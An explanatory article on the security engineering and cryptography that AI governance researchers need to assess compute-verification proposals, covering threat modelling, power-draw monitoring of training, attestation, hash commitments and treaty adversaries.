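# How AI governance researchers learn security engineering and cryptography

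## What security knowledge does AI governance call for?

AI governance is the work of deciding which rules should apply to the development and use of artificial intelligence, and of enforcing them. AI governance researchers study or draft these rules, technical standards, and agreements between states. They work at think tanks, universities, companies and government departments. Much of the work is legal, economic or diplomatic. Security engineering becomes relevant when someone asks how an outsider could tell whether a company or country is keeping a rule it has accepted.

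Rules on computing power are the usual example. Training a large AI model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and many proposals would require a developer whose training run exceeds a set number of operations to register it, report it or submit to an audit. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, cite Executive Order 14110, which for a time required developers in the United States to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could report a lower figure, or none, and a rule that relies on self-reporting provides no way to detect this.

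A verification proposal is a scheme for one party, the verifier, to check the claims that another party, the prover, makes about its AI chips, training runs or deployed models. The prover might be an AI company and the verifier a regulator, or both might be states that have signed a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers the treaty case, where verification means checking that all parties follow the rules they agreed on, such as a rule that states deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks to international security.

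*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes a way to check what work a data centre did. The prover runs the data centre and declares what work its chips did. The verifier captures all traffic into and out of the data centre, timestamps it and computes its hash, a short string calculated from the data so that nobody can feasibly find other data with the same string. If a question comes up later, the prover has to show that the declared work matches the hashes. A match gives the verifier reason to believe that no undeclared work ran there. To judge whether the declared work was allowed, the verifier needs other evidence as well as the hashes.

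*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides international AI agreements into three parts: rules, institutions that enforce the rules and settle disputes, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and on-site inspections. Governance researchers are mostly familiar with rules and institutions. But the technical mechanisms limit what the rules can credibly require, and a mechanism that works only when everyone is honest provides no more assurance than a signed agreement alone.

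### The basic terms

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of what they want to protect, whom they want to protect it from, what resources and access that opponent has, and what they take on trust. The things they take on trust are called trust assumptions. The security claim is true only if these assumptions hold, and the scheme itself does not check them.

Kimpson and colleagues describe their threat model in a way that a newcomer can follow. They ask how much hidden computation a verifier could rule out by metering the electricity that AI chips draw. The prover controls the machine and may want to run undeclared work, while the verifier reads a meter outside the chips. The researchers assume that the prover cannot forge the readings and that the declared work really ran, though a power meter alone cannot confirm the second assumption. Under these assumptions, they find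 that power readings alone constrain computation only weakly. In the worst case on NVIDIA A100 chips, the readings could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in the declared number format over the whole period.

Power draw is a side channel, meaning a physical effect, such as timing, power use or heat, that leaks information. Attackers use side channels to extract secrets from computers, but here the verifier uses one for inspection. The meter then needs protection too, and often the realistic aim is tamper evidence, which means that physical interference shows afterwards. A numbered seal across a cabinet door, for example, does not keep anyone out, so it is useful only if an inspector comes back to check it.

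Recomputation means checking a declared AI workload by rerunning a sample of it and comparing the results. Kimpson and colleagues reduce their figure from 1.16 to 0.059 by letting the verifier rerun the declared work and placing the prover under the tightest restrictions they consider.

Other proposals do the checking with hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to an AI chip that report on its use or limit it. The candidates in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) include ones that would report the amount of compute, the data and the techniques used in a training run without revealing the model to the inspector.

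Many of these ideas build on two existing technologies, remote attestation and trusted execution environments. In remote attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a report of the software or firmware it is running, so that someone far away can check the report's contents and origin. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner.

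A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could in principle use one to show that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model secret.

A red team is a group that attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, players practice legally by solving security puzzles to recover a hidden string.

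### Where the demand came from

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) was an early and influential statement of the need for security knowledge in AI governance. It argued that AI companies had published many ethics principles, but that these were not binding and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them. It called on developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough that evidence could show them to be false. The paper grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco, and its 59 authors came from AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the chip maker Intel, among other places.

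Three of their ten recommendations draw directly on security: AI developers should run red-team exercises, they should build and share tools for privacy-preserving machine learning, and industry and academia should work together on security features for AI chips. Privacy-preserving machine learning uses techniques, many from cryptography, that protect data or models while a computation uses them.

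Brundage and colleagues wrote that implementing the privacy techniques was outside a typical AI developer's skill set, and that the main adopters so far had been large technology companies with their own experts in both machine learning and cryptography. Trusted execution environments, also called secure enclaves, were available only on general-purpose chips, and researchers had already broken some of the assumptions behind these environments. None of the paper's ten recommendations concerns training policy researchers. The paper strongly suggests that someone in governance would need to be able to judge the mechanisms it recommends, though it does not say so.

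The hardware has since advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the confidential computing feature on NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chip as currently the most relevant for governance, because the trusted execution environment is on the AI chip itself. The survey still lists governance-grade use of such environments as needing research and development.

In the summer of 2026, employees of leading AI companies began to ask for checking tools too. In July, 1,224 of them signed a statement, which thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces in full. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort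 to develop those tools, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague. The signatories did not say what the tools are, which is the point that matters most to a verification researcher. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, came closer when he separately called for "credible, verifiable international coordination".

In September, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists with access much like an employee's. He called this the key step for making any commitment on pace verifiable. The evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). The next steps would be coordination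 among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and he included testing and auditing among five principles for legislation.

All of these calls require checking, but the skills needed differ. An evaluator inside a company needs to understand its training pipelines, access controls and internal records. Rival states are unlikely to give each other's inspectors that kind of access, so checks between them would rely more on meters, chip mechanisms and cryptography. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances in AI, with verification as a key part because the parties do not trust each other.

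Support for verification technology extends beyond people who want to slow AI down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they still recommend faster work on verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties".

### Four levels of competence

People who read, write and act on verification proposals need different amounts of security knowledge. It helps to distinguish four abilities: following a proposal, questioning it, commissioning a review of it, and building or breaking the mechanism it relies on. Suppose a ministry receives a proposal for AI chips to run training jobs inside a trusted execution environment and send attestation reports to a regulator.

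Following the proposal means being able to restate it without distorting it, which takes more than vocabulary. An attestation report shows which software a chip is running, but it does not by itself show that the training run stayed under a treaty's threshold. A briefing that confuses the two will mislead a minister. Legislative staff, officials who brief decision makers and most people in policy or communications jobs need this level of understanding. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, a career review from an organisation that advises people on choosing socially useful work, describes the audience for such briefings as smart generalists. They want somebody who can explain why model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are hard to secure, or what a compute threshold means in practice.

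To question a proposal, researchers need to find its trust assumptions, including unstated ones, and ask what happens if one of them fails. For example, they might ask who holds the signing keys, or whether the security claim covers an owner with physical access to the chip and months to attack it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that properties a trusted execution environment has shown under a data-centre threat model may not hold for devices in the field.

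Safety engineering already has a format for such questions, which Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing. It breaks a case into claims, arguments and evidence, and labels claims made without justification as assumptions. A researcher can analyze a verification proposal this way with pencil and paper.

Questioning does not always involve cryptography. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States set a performance threshold when it restricted chip exports in October 2022, and within months Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip of the same underlying design with one specification altered just enough to fall below it. Someone drafting the rules needed to ask which specification the company could change most cheaply, and to know enough about chips to recognise the answer. Think-tank researchers who write or compare proposals need this level of knowledge, as do officials who draft chip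 rules and technical advisers to treaty negotiators.

Commissioning a security review takes a different kind of judgement. The person has to write a brief for outside specialists that turns a concern into a stated attacker, a budget, a time period and a definition of what counts as a break. They have to know whether the concern calls for a cryptographer or someone who takes chips apart. They also have to interpret the result cautiously, because a small team's failure to break a system in three weeks is weak evidence that a state couldn't break it in three years. Research directors, grant-makers and heads of government technical offices need this ability, and some of them could acquire it without having written secure code.

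Security engineers, chip designers and cryptographers build and break the mechanism, but some governance jobs also require those skills. 80,000 Hours lists third-party auditors who examine companies' use of compute and their information security, and an auditor who cannot find a weakness is of little use to the regulator relying on the audit. Staff at technical standards bodies may need these skills too.

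An engineer who has built a sound mechanism still needs a colleague who knows whether states would accept it, so these levels do not rank engineers above everyone else. *How to Catch a GPU* analyzes technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. Brundage and colleagues point out that people may not demand verification of a claim even when it is possible, and that an imbalance of power can prevent correction even after a claim turns out to be false.

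### How much is enough

The technical expertise expected of newcomers varies. 80,000 Hours says many roles need less of it than people often assume. It reports that a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning is often highly valued in Washington, and that explaining ideas clearly to non-experts often matters more than working at the research frontier. By contrast, the systems security track at MATS, a research fellowship, asks applicants for "real depth in systems or security work".

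Most of this conflict arises because 80,000 Hours and the MATS track have different jobs in mind. The "many roles" 80,000 Hours refers to mostly involve following and explaining, with some questioning, while the MATS track is for people who will build defences and demonstrate attacks. 80,000 Hours also makes an exception for hardware and information security, where it calls deep expertise "unusually valuable" for governance.

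Some of the conflict remains, and it concerns the researchers who question proposals. 80,000 Hours reports how employers respond to candidates. If a policy office prizes an adviser with a modest technical degree, that shows such people are scarce there. It is weak evidence that the adviser would notice a fault in an attestation scheme, because there may be nobody at the office who can test whether they would.

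The difficulty lies in the assumptions a paper leaves unstated. Kimpson and colleagues state that they assume the declared work ran. If a less careful paper left this out, readers would have to spot the assumption themselves, which takes some knowledge of how similar schemes have failed. That is much more than the ability to follow a machine-learning paper, which 80,000 Hours treats as part of the baseline, but far less than the ability to build the meter. The baseline looks too low for people who write verification proposals.

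Deep knowledge comes one field at a time. The traffic-hashing scheme depends on network equipment, cryptography and knowledge of how AI workloads behave, and someone who could break one of those parts may only be able to follow the other two. Brundage and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the work. Experts drafted the parts on mechanisms they knew, outside reviewers commented on particular portions, and the lead authors narrowed the paper's scope as the reviews came in, to "stay in our lane".

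## How does a researcher judge a verification proposal as an attacker would?

A researcher who could not break a mechanism can still question it well by using threat modelling, a routine from security engineering. The researcher writes down a threat model and then asks how an attacker could defeat the design, preferably before anyone builds it.

The routine depends on a habit of mind that Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer, described in his 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*. He recalled opening a toy ant farm that came without ants, only a card for the buyer to fill in with an address so that the company could mail some. His friend was surprised that ants could be mailed, while Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how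 to make them fail. He suspected that this outlook is much harder to teach than cryptography or other technical subjects.

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, offers something easier to teach. His book *Threat Modeling* (2014) organises the work around four questions, which he now words as: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job? For a verification proposal, a reviewer can expand these into seven steps:

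1. State the claim that the proposal should establish.
2. List what each side needs to protect.
3. Name the adversary, with its budget, access and motive.
4. Draw the trust boundaries.
5. List the classes of attack.
6. Ask what each defence assumes.
7. Say what remains possible once the defences are in place.

### Stating the claim

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* is a plan to install verification equipment in a working data centre and have an independent red team attack it. It contains a claim that a researcher can practise on: "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period". A cluster is a group of AI chips that work together. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, whereas training changes the model's weights.

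A treaty could well rest on such a claim. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement, proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, under which inspectors would check that monitored chips do only permitted work, such as inference on existing models, and no large-scale training.

Nearly every word of the claim needs a precise definition. "This cluster" could mean a list of serial numbers or whichever chips are in a building at the time. "The reporting period" might include maintenance nights when nobody collected evidence. "Only" could mean no training at all, or less than some tolerance. Even a 1% tolerance could leave a large cluster enough room for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation that the original training took, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

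"Inference" is the hardest word to define. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) counts a five-second stretch of activity as training if it contains at least one complete update of the model's weights. An auditor can apply that definition, but it leaves out work that serves a future model without updating any weights, such as using one model to write text for training another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers separate rules for such synthetic data, with inspectors reviewing the training data itself.

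A reviewer should also ask whether the claim, if true, would show compliance with the rule behind it. The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that it often would not, because the split between training and inference is a coarse total, and knowing it is not enough to guard against covert AI development. A claim about this split can therefore support a rule that limits training, but a rule that forbids particular kinds of research or use would need evidence about individual workloads.

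### What to protect, and from whom

The verifier needs to protect its evidence. For the inference claim, this means the list of chips, the sensor readings, the records of declared work and any keys that sign them. The prover needs to protect other things, above all model weights, customers' prompts and trade secrets, and it may regard the verifier as a threat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a monitoring device could have hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They suggest that both sides agree on simple, openly published designs, and that the prover scan the devices and limit what they can transmit. If a proposal protects only the verifier's interests, governments may refuse to sign it even if the engineering is sound.

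The adversary needs a fuller description than "a bad actor". Three versions are useful for the inference claim:

- A careless firm has no wish to deceive anyone, but it loses track of machines and jobs.
- A firm that wants to cheat hopes to train a model quietly. It controls the software on its chips and writes its own records, and it will pay for concealment as long as cheating is profitable.
- A state can do all of this, can compel companies to help, and may not need the project to make money.

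In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the state trying to defeat verification belongs to the most capable of the five categories of attacker defined in a RAND report, has physical access to the chips, and can potentially spend billions of dollars on the effort. They say a defence should make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long, though weaker measures could still be useful in combination. A reader can use a standard like this to check whether a proposal achieves what it aims to.

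### Trust boundaries and attack trees

A trust boundary is a line on a diagram marking where information or control passes between parties that do not trust each other. To find the boundaries, the reviewer draws a box for each component, such as the chips, their software, the sensor, the cables and the office that keeps the job records, and notes who controls it.

In Kimpson's experiment, the verifier owns a current probe clamped around a chip's power supply, and the operator controls the software on the chip but cannot touch the probe. In the traffic-hashing scheme, the boundary between verifier and operator lies at the data centre's connection to the outside world. A mechanism built into the chip puts the verifier's evidence inside hardware the prover owns, which is one reason Baker and colleagues consider the hardware security problems of on-chip verification uniquely severe.

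Attacks can then go on an attack tree, which Schneier introduced to a wide readership in 1999. The attacker's goal is the root, and the branches are ways of reaching it. At some forks any one branch is enough, and at others the attacker needs all of them. Analysts can attach a cost or a skill to each branch and read off the cheapest route. For the inference claim, the root is "train a model during the reporting period without the verifier finding out", and the main branches are these classes of attack:

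- disguise training as inference on the declared cluster
- falsify the evidence, meaning the sensor readings, the records or the baseline that the verifier compares them with
- route activity around the sensor, so that it leaves no trace there
- train on chips that the verifier does not know about
- do work that serves a new model but falls outside the definition of training
- recruit or coerce somebody on the verifier's side.

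To falsify a sealed sensor's readings, an attacker needs both access to the sensor and a way past the next inspection. The attacker could instead train on chips the verifier doesn't know about, which requires no contact with the sensor.

Baker and colleagues argue that a rational prover picks the route where it is least likely to get caught, so a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. They divide the verifier's task into four parts: checking that declared work happened as described, that it obeys the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. The exception is that a prover might combine violations in several parts, each too small to notice on its own, and reviewers could easily miss this possibility. Cryptographic commitments and random sampling can considerably strengthen the check on declared work, but they don't help find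 hidden data centres.

### What each defence assumes

Kimpson's experiment shows why this question is worth asking about every defence. The monitor he tested learns only from permitted work, so it needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the current that a chip draws while it does this work. Software learns what the work looks like from one batch of recordings and sets an alarm threshold from another, and the two batches together form the reference. Anything sufficiently unlike the reference sets off the alarm.

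With a complete reference, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained prohibited training, including training disguised by five concealment strategies. It also found all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Kimpson then damaged the reference in several ways and sorted the results into loud and silent failures. When he left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which made it useless, but the verifier would notice at once. When idle time was missing from the learning batch but present in the threshold batch, the software scored idle time as anomalous and raised the threshold to accommodate it. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and stayed quiet during permitted work. An honest mistake could produce this failure, and a verifier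 would have trouble telling it from the outside, because a monitor in a law-abiding data centre would also be quiet.

A verifier can catch that mistake with a positive control, by running training openly and checking that the alarm goes off. The working monitor flagged all of the open training and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. Deliberate contamination is harder to catch. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the threshold, and the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training. It still flagged more than 99% of open training, so the positive control would have passed. The defence therefore assumes that no training ran while the verifier was recording its reference, which is a smaller version of the claim it is supposed to check. A reviewer would want to know who supervised the recording, and how.

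Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who tailors the concealment to it, and the work covers one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The results show that the method can work on a small scale, but an attacker would start with the conditions Kimpson did not test.

Other defences rest on different assumptions. Network taps copy the data that passes along cables, and *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges that taps are only as good as the guarantee that no data goes around them. Interconnect limits cap how fast groups of chips can exchange data, and they rely on ordinary training needing much more data exchange than inference. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such caps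 did separate the two. That assumption may not hold in future. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, although it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models. A reviewer should therefore ask how long a defence will last as well as whether it works today.

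### Where the verdict changes

The table sets out what the inference claim depends on, and how far each dependency holds against the three adversaries.

| The claim depends on | Careless firm | Firm that wants to cheat | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest job records | Yes, with mistakes | No | No |
| A complete list of chips | Probably, after a stock check | Only with inspection | Only with inspection and tracking of chips from the factory |
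| Genuine sensor readings | Yes | Yes, if the verifier owns and seals the sensor | Only if the verifier also trusts the sensor's manufacture |
| Chips that behave as their maker describes | Yes | Yes | Not safe to assume |
| No training on other chips | A question to the firm may settle it | Needs checks on other cloud providers | Evidence from this cluster cannot show it |
| **Verdict** | Accept, with records and spot checks | Accept for this cluster, with a stated margin | Unproven |

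Ordinary paperwork is mostly enough to check a careless firm, whose likely violation is a forgotten fine-tuning job or an engineer using idle chips over a weekend. Ansari rates cloud providers' billing and usage records as deployable today, and reports that software using such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator was not trying to hide it. A regulator could accept the firm's claim on this evidence and correct errors as they appear.

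That evidence is much weaker if the firm intends to cheat. Kimpson reviews two earlier classifiers that recognised training with 97% and 98% accuracy. Against some disguises they had not encountered before, one classifier's detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%, though a second test restored it to at least 98%, and the other's fell to 43%. Accuracy measured on cooperative operators is therefore weak evidence of accuracy against hostile ones, and a policy paper that quotes an accuracy figure should state which kind of operator it came from.

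A sensor outside the firm's control does better, and evading it takes more computation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter that reads a whole facility's power use. Large-scale training alternates between computing and communicating about once a second, which creates a rhythm in the power draw. Of the eight strategies tested for hiding this rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, training with this strategy took 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

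A firm that pays for its chips by the hour might well give up at that price. A reviewer could then conclude that, if the meter is genuine and the simulation resembles a real facility, a determined operator has up to a 13% chance of hiding a day of large-scale training. The researchers say they have no measurements from a real facility with many chips, and that other loads with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

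The same added costs might not deter a state. An extra 93% to 267% makes hidden training roughly two to four times as expensive as open training, whereas Scher and Thiergart wanted violations to take about 100 times as long. One figure measures cost and the other time, but the gap is large enough to matter. A government that badly wants a model could accept a fourfold cost. It can also attack parts of the system that a firm cannot reach.

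### Work that nobody declares

Even a perfectly accurate verdict on the cluster covers only that cluster. A firm could comply with a rule there and train its model at another cloud provider. Ansari describes how a customer might split a run among several providers to keep each piece below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers divide up deposits. A state could use a data centre it has never reported.

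Verification proposals usually acknowledge that an attacker could use undeclared computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts undeclared computing resources outside its scope. Lucid Computing writes that it cannot verify undeclared computers without its equipment, "which is a risk in any governance regime". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* accepts that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out training in secret data centres. It adds that monitoring what people use inference for would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all of the relevant clusters, because inference needs relatively few chips.

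These are reasonable limits for a technical paper, but a policy brief may cite the paper and leave them out, turning "no undeclared work on this cluster" into "no undeclared work". A reviewer can guard against this by asking which other mechanism is meant to find hidden chips, and whether anyone has shown that it works.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for data centres. They write that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register new chips at the factory and monitor them afterwards. They admit that millions of relevant chips already exist and that they know of no central register of them. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. Satellite images are of limited help because a determined state could put a data centre underground or inside a building that looks like something else.

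### When everyone except the verifier may collude

Baker and colleagues describe an adversary that most security engineers never plan for. In their scenarios, a government may coordinate the company that designs the chip, the factory that makes it, the cloud provider that runs it and the customer who uses it to work together against the verifier.

Commercial security nearly always requires the customer to trust someone. Suppose a hospital analyses patient records on rented AI chips and worries that the cloud provider will look at the data. It uses a trusted execution environment and checks the attestation report, but it still trusts its own programmers and the chip's maker, whose key in the chip signs the report. If the maker is colluding with the provider, the signature proves very little, because the maker could have altered the chip or kept a way to imitate it.

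Baker and colleagues give further examples of checks that are pointless for commercial users but essential for verification. Commercial users don't need to compare a finished chip with its published design if they trust the designer to have done so, and they don't need an external power meter if they trust the chip's performance counters. Malicious code is a minor concern for users who wrote the code themselves.

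It is sensible for companies to assume they can trust their suppliers. A chip maker that betrayed its customers would lose them, and a buyer who trusted no supplier could not buy a computer. Protection against suppliers is also expensive and slows hardware down. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to accept lower performance for security. Ansari notes that confidential computing products generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. NVIDIA added security features to its H100 chip to meet the needs of cloud customers who share hardware.

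Hiring a security expert is therefore not enough. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists, and a large fraction of the computer security experts among them pointed out ways these scenarios differ from their usual threat models. An expert who reviews a treaty proposal with a commercial adversary in mind may approve it for reasons that hold against that adversary but not against a government. The governance researcher can help here, because judging whether a government could direct its chip makers and cloud companies takes knowledge of politics and law.

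Collusion on this scale also has weaknesses. Many people would have to keep the secret. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would by default know about a change to an existing design, because it requires several approvals. A treaty could also allow on-site inspections, which commercial customers rarely get. According to Ansari, even a state could not economically tamper with thousands of chips one at a time. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacture is more dangerous, since it would affect a whole production run.

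### Do policy writers lack this skill?

Some people who work on verification think that policy writers neglect threat models. Ansari makes this criticism most directly in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), which opens with the complaint that policy researchers, legal scholars and political scientists write almost all of the governance literature on hardware mechanisms. Ansari argues that these writers invoke trusted execution environments or "hardware kill switches" without assessing whether anyone can build them, at what cost, how soon, or "against what threat model".

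To fill the gap, Ansari reviewed the literature on compute governance from 2022 to 2026 along with engineering research, and merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated each mechanism "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative", taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The scale is adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how close a technology is to working use. Ansari then judged how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty and industry self-regulation.

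The main finding is that domestic regulators can already use several mechanisms, including cloud records and access controls, but much of what a treaty needs still requires research. This includes on-chip metering of computation, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and hardware off-switches. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough chips carry them.

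The mismatch has exceptions. Of the six mechanisms Ansari lists as the core of treaty verification, physical inspection is deployable now and control of the chip supply chain is partly deployable. Inspectors with access to buildings could start before new chips are ready, though a negotiator who read only the abstract might conclude that a treaty has to wait for those chips.

Ansari divides adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups, and nation-states. Firms mostly attack software and procedures, better-funded groups can also exploit side channels, and states have laboratories that can take chips apart. Hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two, and reveal tampering by states. Policy writers can use this standard instead of asking whether a chip is "tamper-proof".

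The taxonomy's readiness ratings are careful, but Ansari acknowledges that they are a single author's assessment, made without a formal process for collecting expert judgements. Some of the taxonomy is also out of date. In April, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. By November, Kimpson had published false-alarm rates for one chip, and the facility study had published rates from a simulation.

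It is much weaker evidence about policy writers. Ansari did not count how many papers lacked a threat model, or compare this gap with others, such as ignorance of chip design or treaty law. The survey even contains counterexamples, since its list of physical attacks on off-switches comes from the same proposal as the off-switch design.

Proposals that state a threat model are easy to find. Scher and Thiergart name their adversary, its access and its budget. Baker and colleagues examine attacks and countermeasures for several mechanisms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* assumes that both prover and verifier are hostile nation-states. Cankaya includes a threat model in the protocol section of *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, and Kimpson gives it a numbered section. But these examples come from a search for good ones, and the researchers mostly have technical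 backgrounds or technical co-authors. The examples show that the practice exists in the field, but we can learn little from them about the lawyers and political scientists Ansari had in mind.

So the claim that threat modelling is the skill policy writers most often lack rests on practitioners' impressions, and none of these works tests it with a survey. To test it, researchers could take a random sample of policy papers that recommend hardware mechanisms and have two readers independently record whether each paper names an adversary, states what it takes on trust and describes what an attacker could still do. Until then, it seems safe to claim only that leaving out the adversary does particular damage in this field. The verdict on a claim as simple as "only inference" can go from acceptable to unproven when the assumed adversary changes, even if the technology stays the same.

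## How much cryptography does a policy researcher need?

Most verification proposals use the same five tools: hash functions, commitments, digital signatures, remote attestation and zero-knowledge proofs. For each tool, a policy researcher needs to know what it guarantees, what it assumes, and which stronger claim people tend to read into it. Most of the remaining work is arithmetic with probabilities. Cryptographers tend to state their assumptions more exactly than other engineers, which helps reviewers, and a researcher can use these statements without being able to prove the theorems behind them. Researchers who want to know why the tools resist attack can consult a cryptography textbook.

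### Hash functions and commitments

The traffic-hashing scheme computes a hash of captured data. Under the widely used SHA-256 function, a hash is 256 bits long, and changing one character of the data gives an unrelated hash. Nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash unless they find a shortcut. In 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function that was still in use. A proposal should therefore name its hash function.

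Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not that their content is true or safe. Different hashes don't show how much the files differ, because changing a single weight in a model changes the hash as completely as replacing the whole model.

People also wrongly assume that a hash always hides the data. If an operator publishes the hash of the number of chips in a hall, anyone can hash every number up to a million in about a second and see which one matches. A commitment prevents this by mixing a secret random number into the data before hashing. The operator hands over the resulting string now and can reveal the data and the random number later. Until then, the verifier learns nothing about the data, and the operator can't later reveal different data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a commitment as locking a large piece of data into a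 short fingerprint, which the prover can later open at chosen positions.

Opening one position requires little data because of a structure called a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry in a log, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. For a log of 10 million entries, the operator can prove that one entry was in the log by supplying the entry and 24 hashes totaling less than a kilobyte.

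A commitment shows only that the log has not changed since the verifier received the root. If the root arrives after the verifier has announced an inspection, the operator could have altered the log before sending it. An operator can also commit to an invented log as easily as to a true one, though policy readers may take the word "commitment" as a promise of honesty.

### Signatures, keys and attestation

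A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature guarantees that someone with the private key signed exactly this document. It identifies the signer only if nobody else has the private key and the person checking has the right public key.

A signature does not show that a document is true. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving what commercial AI services run, rejects signed receipts because the customer wants to detect cheating by the same party that signs them. Signing a log is still useful because the operator cannot later deny having sent it.

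Key management covers who creates the keys, where they are kept, who may use them, and how to cancel them. Many of these questions are about organisations, and a governance researcher can ask them as well as an engineer can. If a thief copies the key that a data centre sensor uses to sign its readings, the thief's signatures will look exactly like the sensor's. The thief can also backdate false readings, because a signature contains no independent evidence of time. The verifier can then rely only on readings it received and stored before the theft, and it may not know when the theft happened.

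Remote attestation relies on a chain of signatures. The chip's maker holds a root key and uses it to sign a certificate for a key inside each chip. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it is loading. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the hash. The random number stops the operator from sending an old report. The verifier then checks the report against the chip's certificate, the certificate against the maker's root key, and the hash against a list of approved software.

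If every check passes, a key that the maker certified has signed a report containing an approved hash. To conclude from this that a genuine chip is running harmless software, a reader must also assume that the key never left the chip, that the maker certified only genuine chips, and that the approved software does what its authors intended.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, notes that current products typically cannot handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Attestation adds little overhead, however. Song cites measurements on NVIDIA's H100 chip in which protected execution reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with a single request.

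### Checking a sample of a log

Commitments are most useful when combined with random checks. Suppose a rule allows an operator to serve only one approved model. The operator answers 10 million requests in a month, logs each request and reply, and commits to the log by sending the verifier the log's Merkle root. The verifier then picks *n* entries at random, and the operator opens them. The verifier reruns each of those requests on the approved model and compares the replies.

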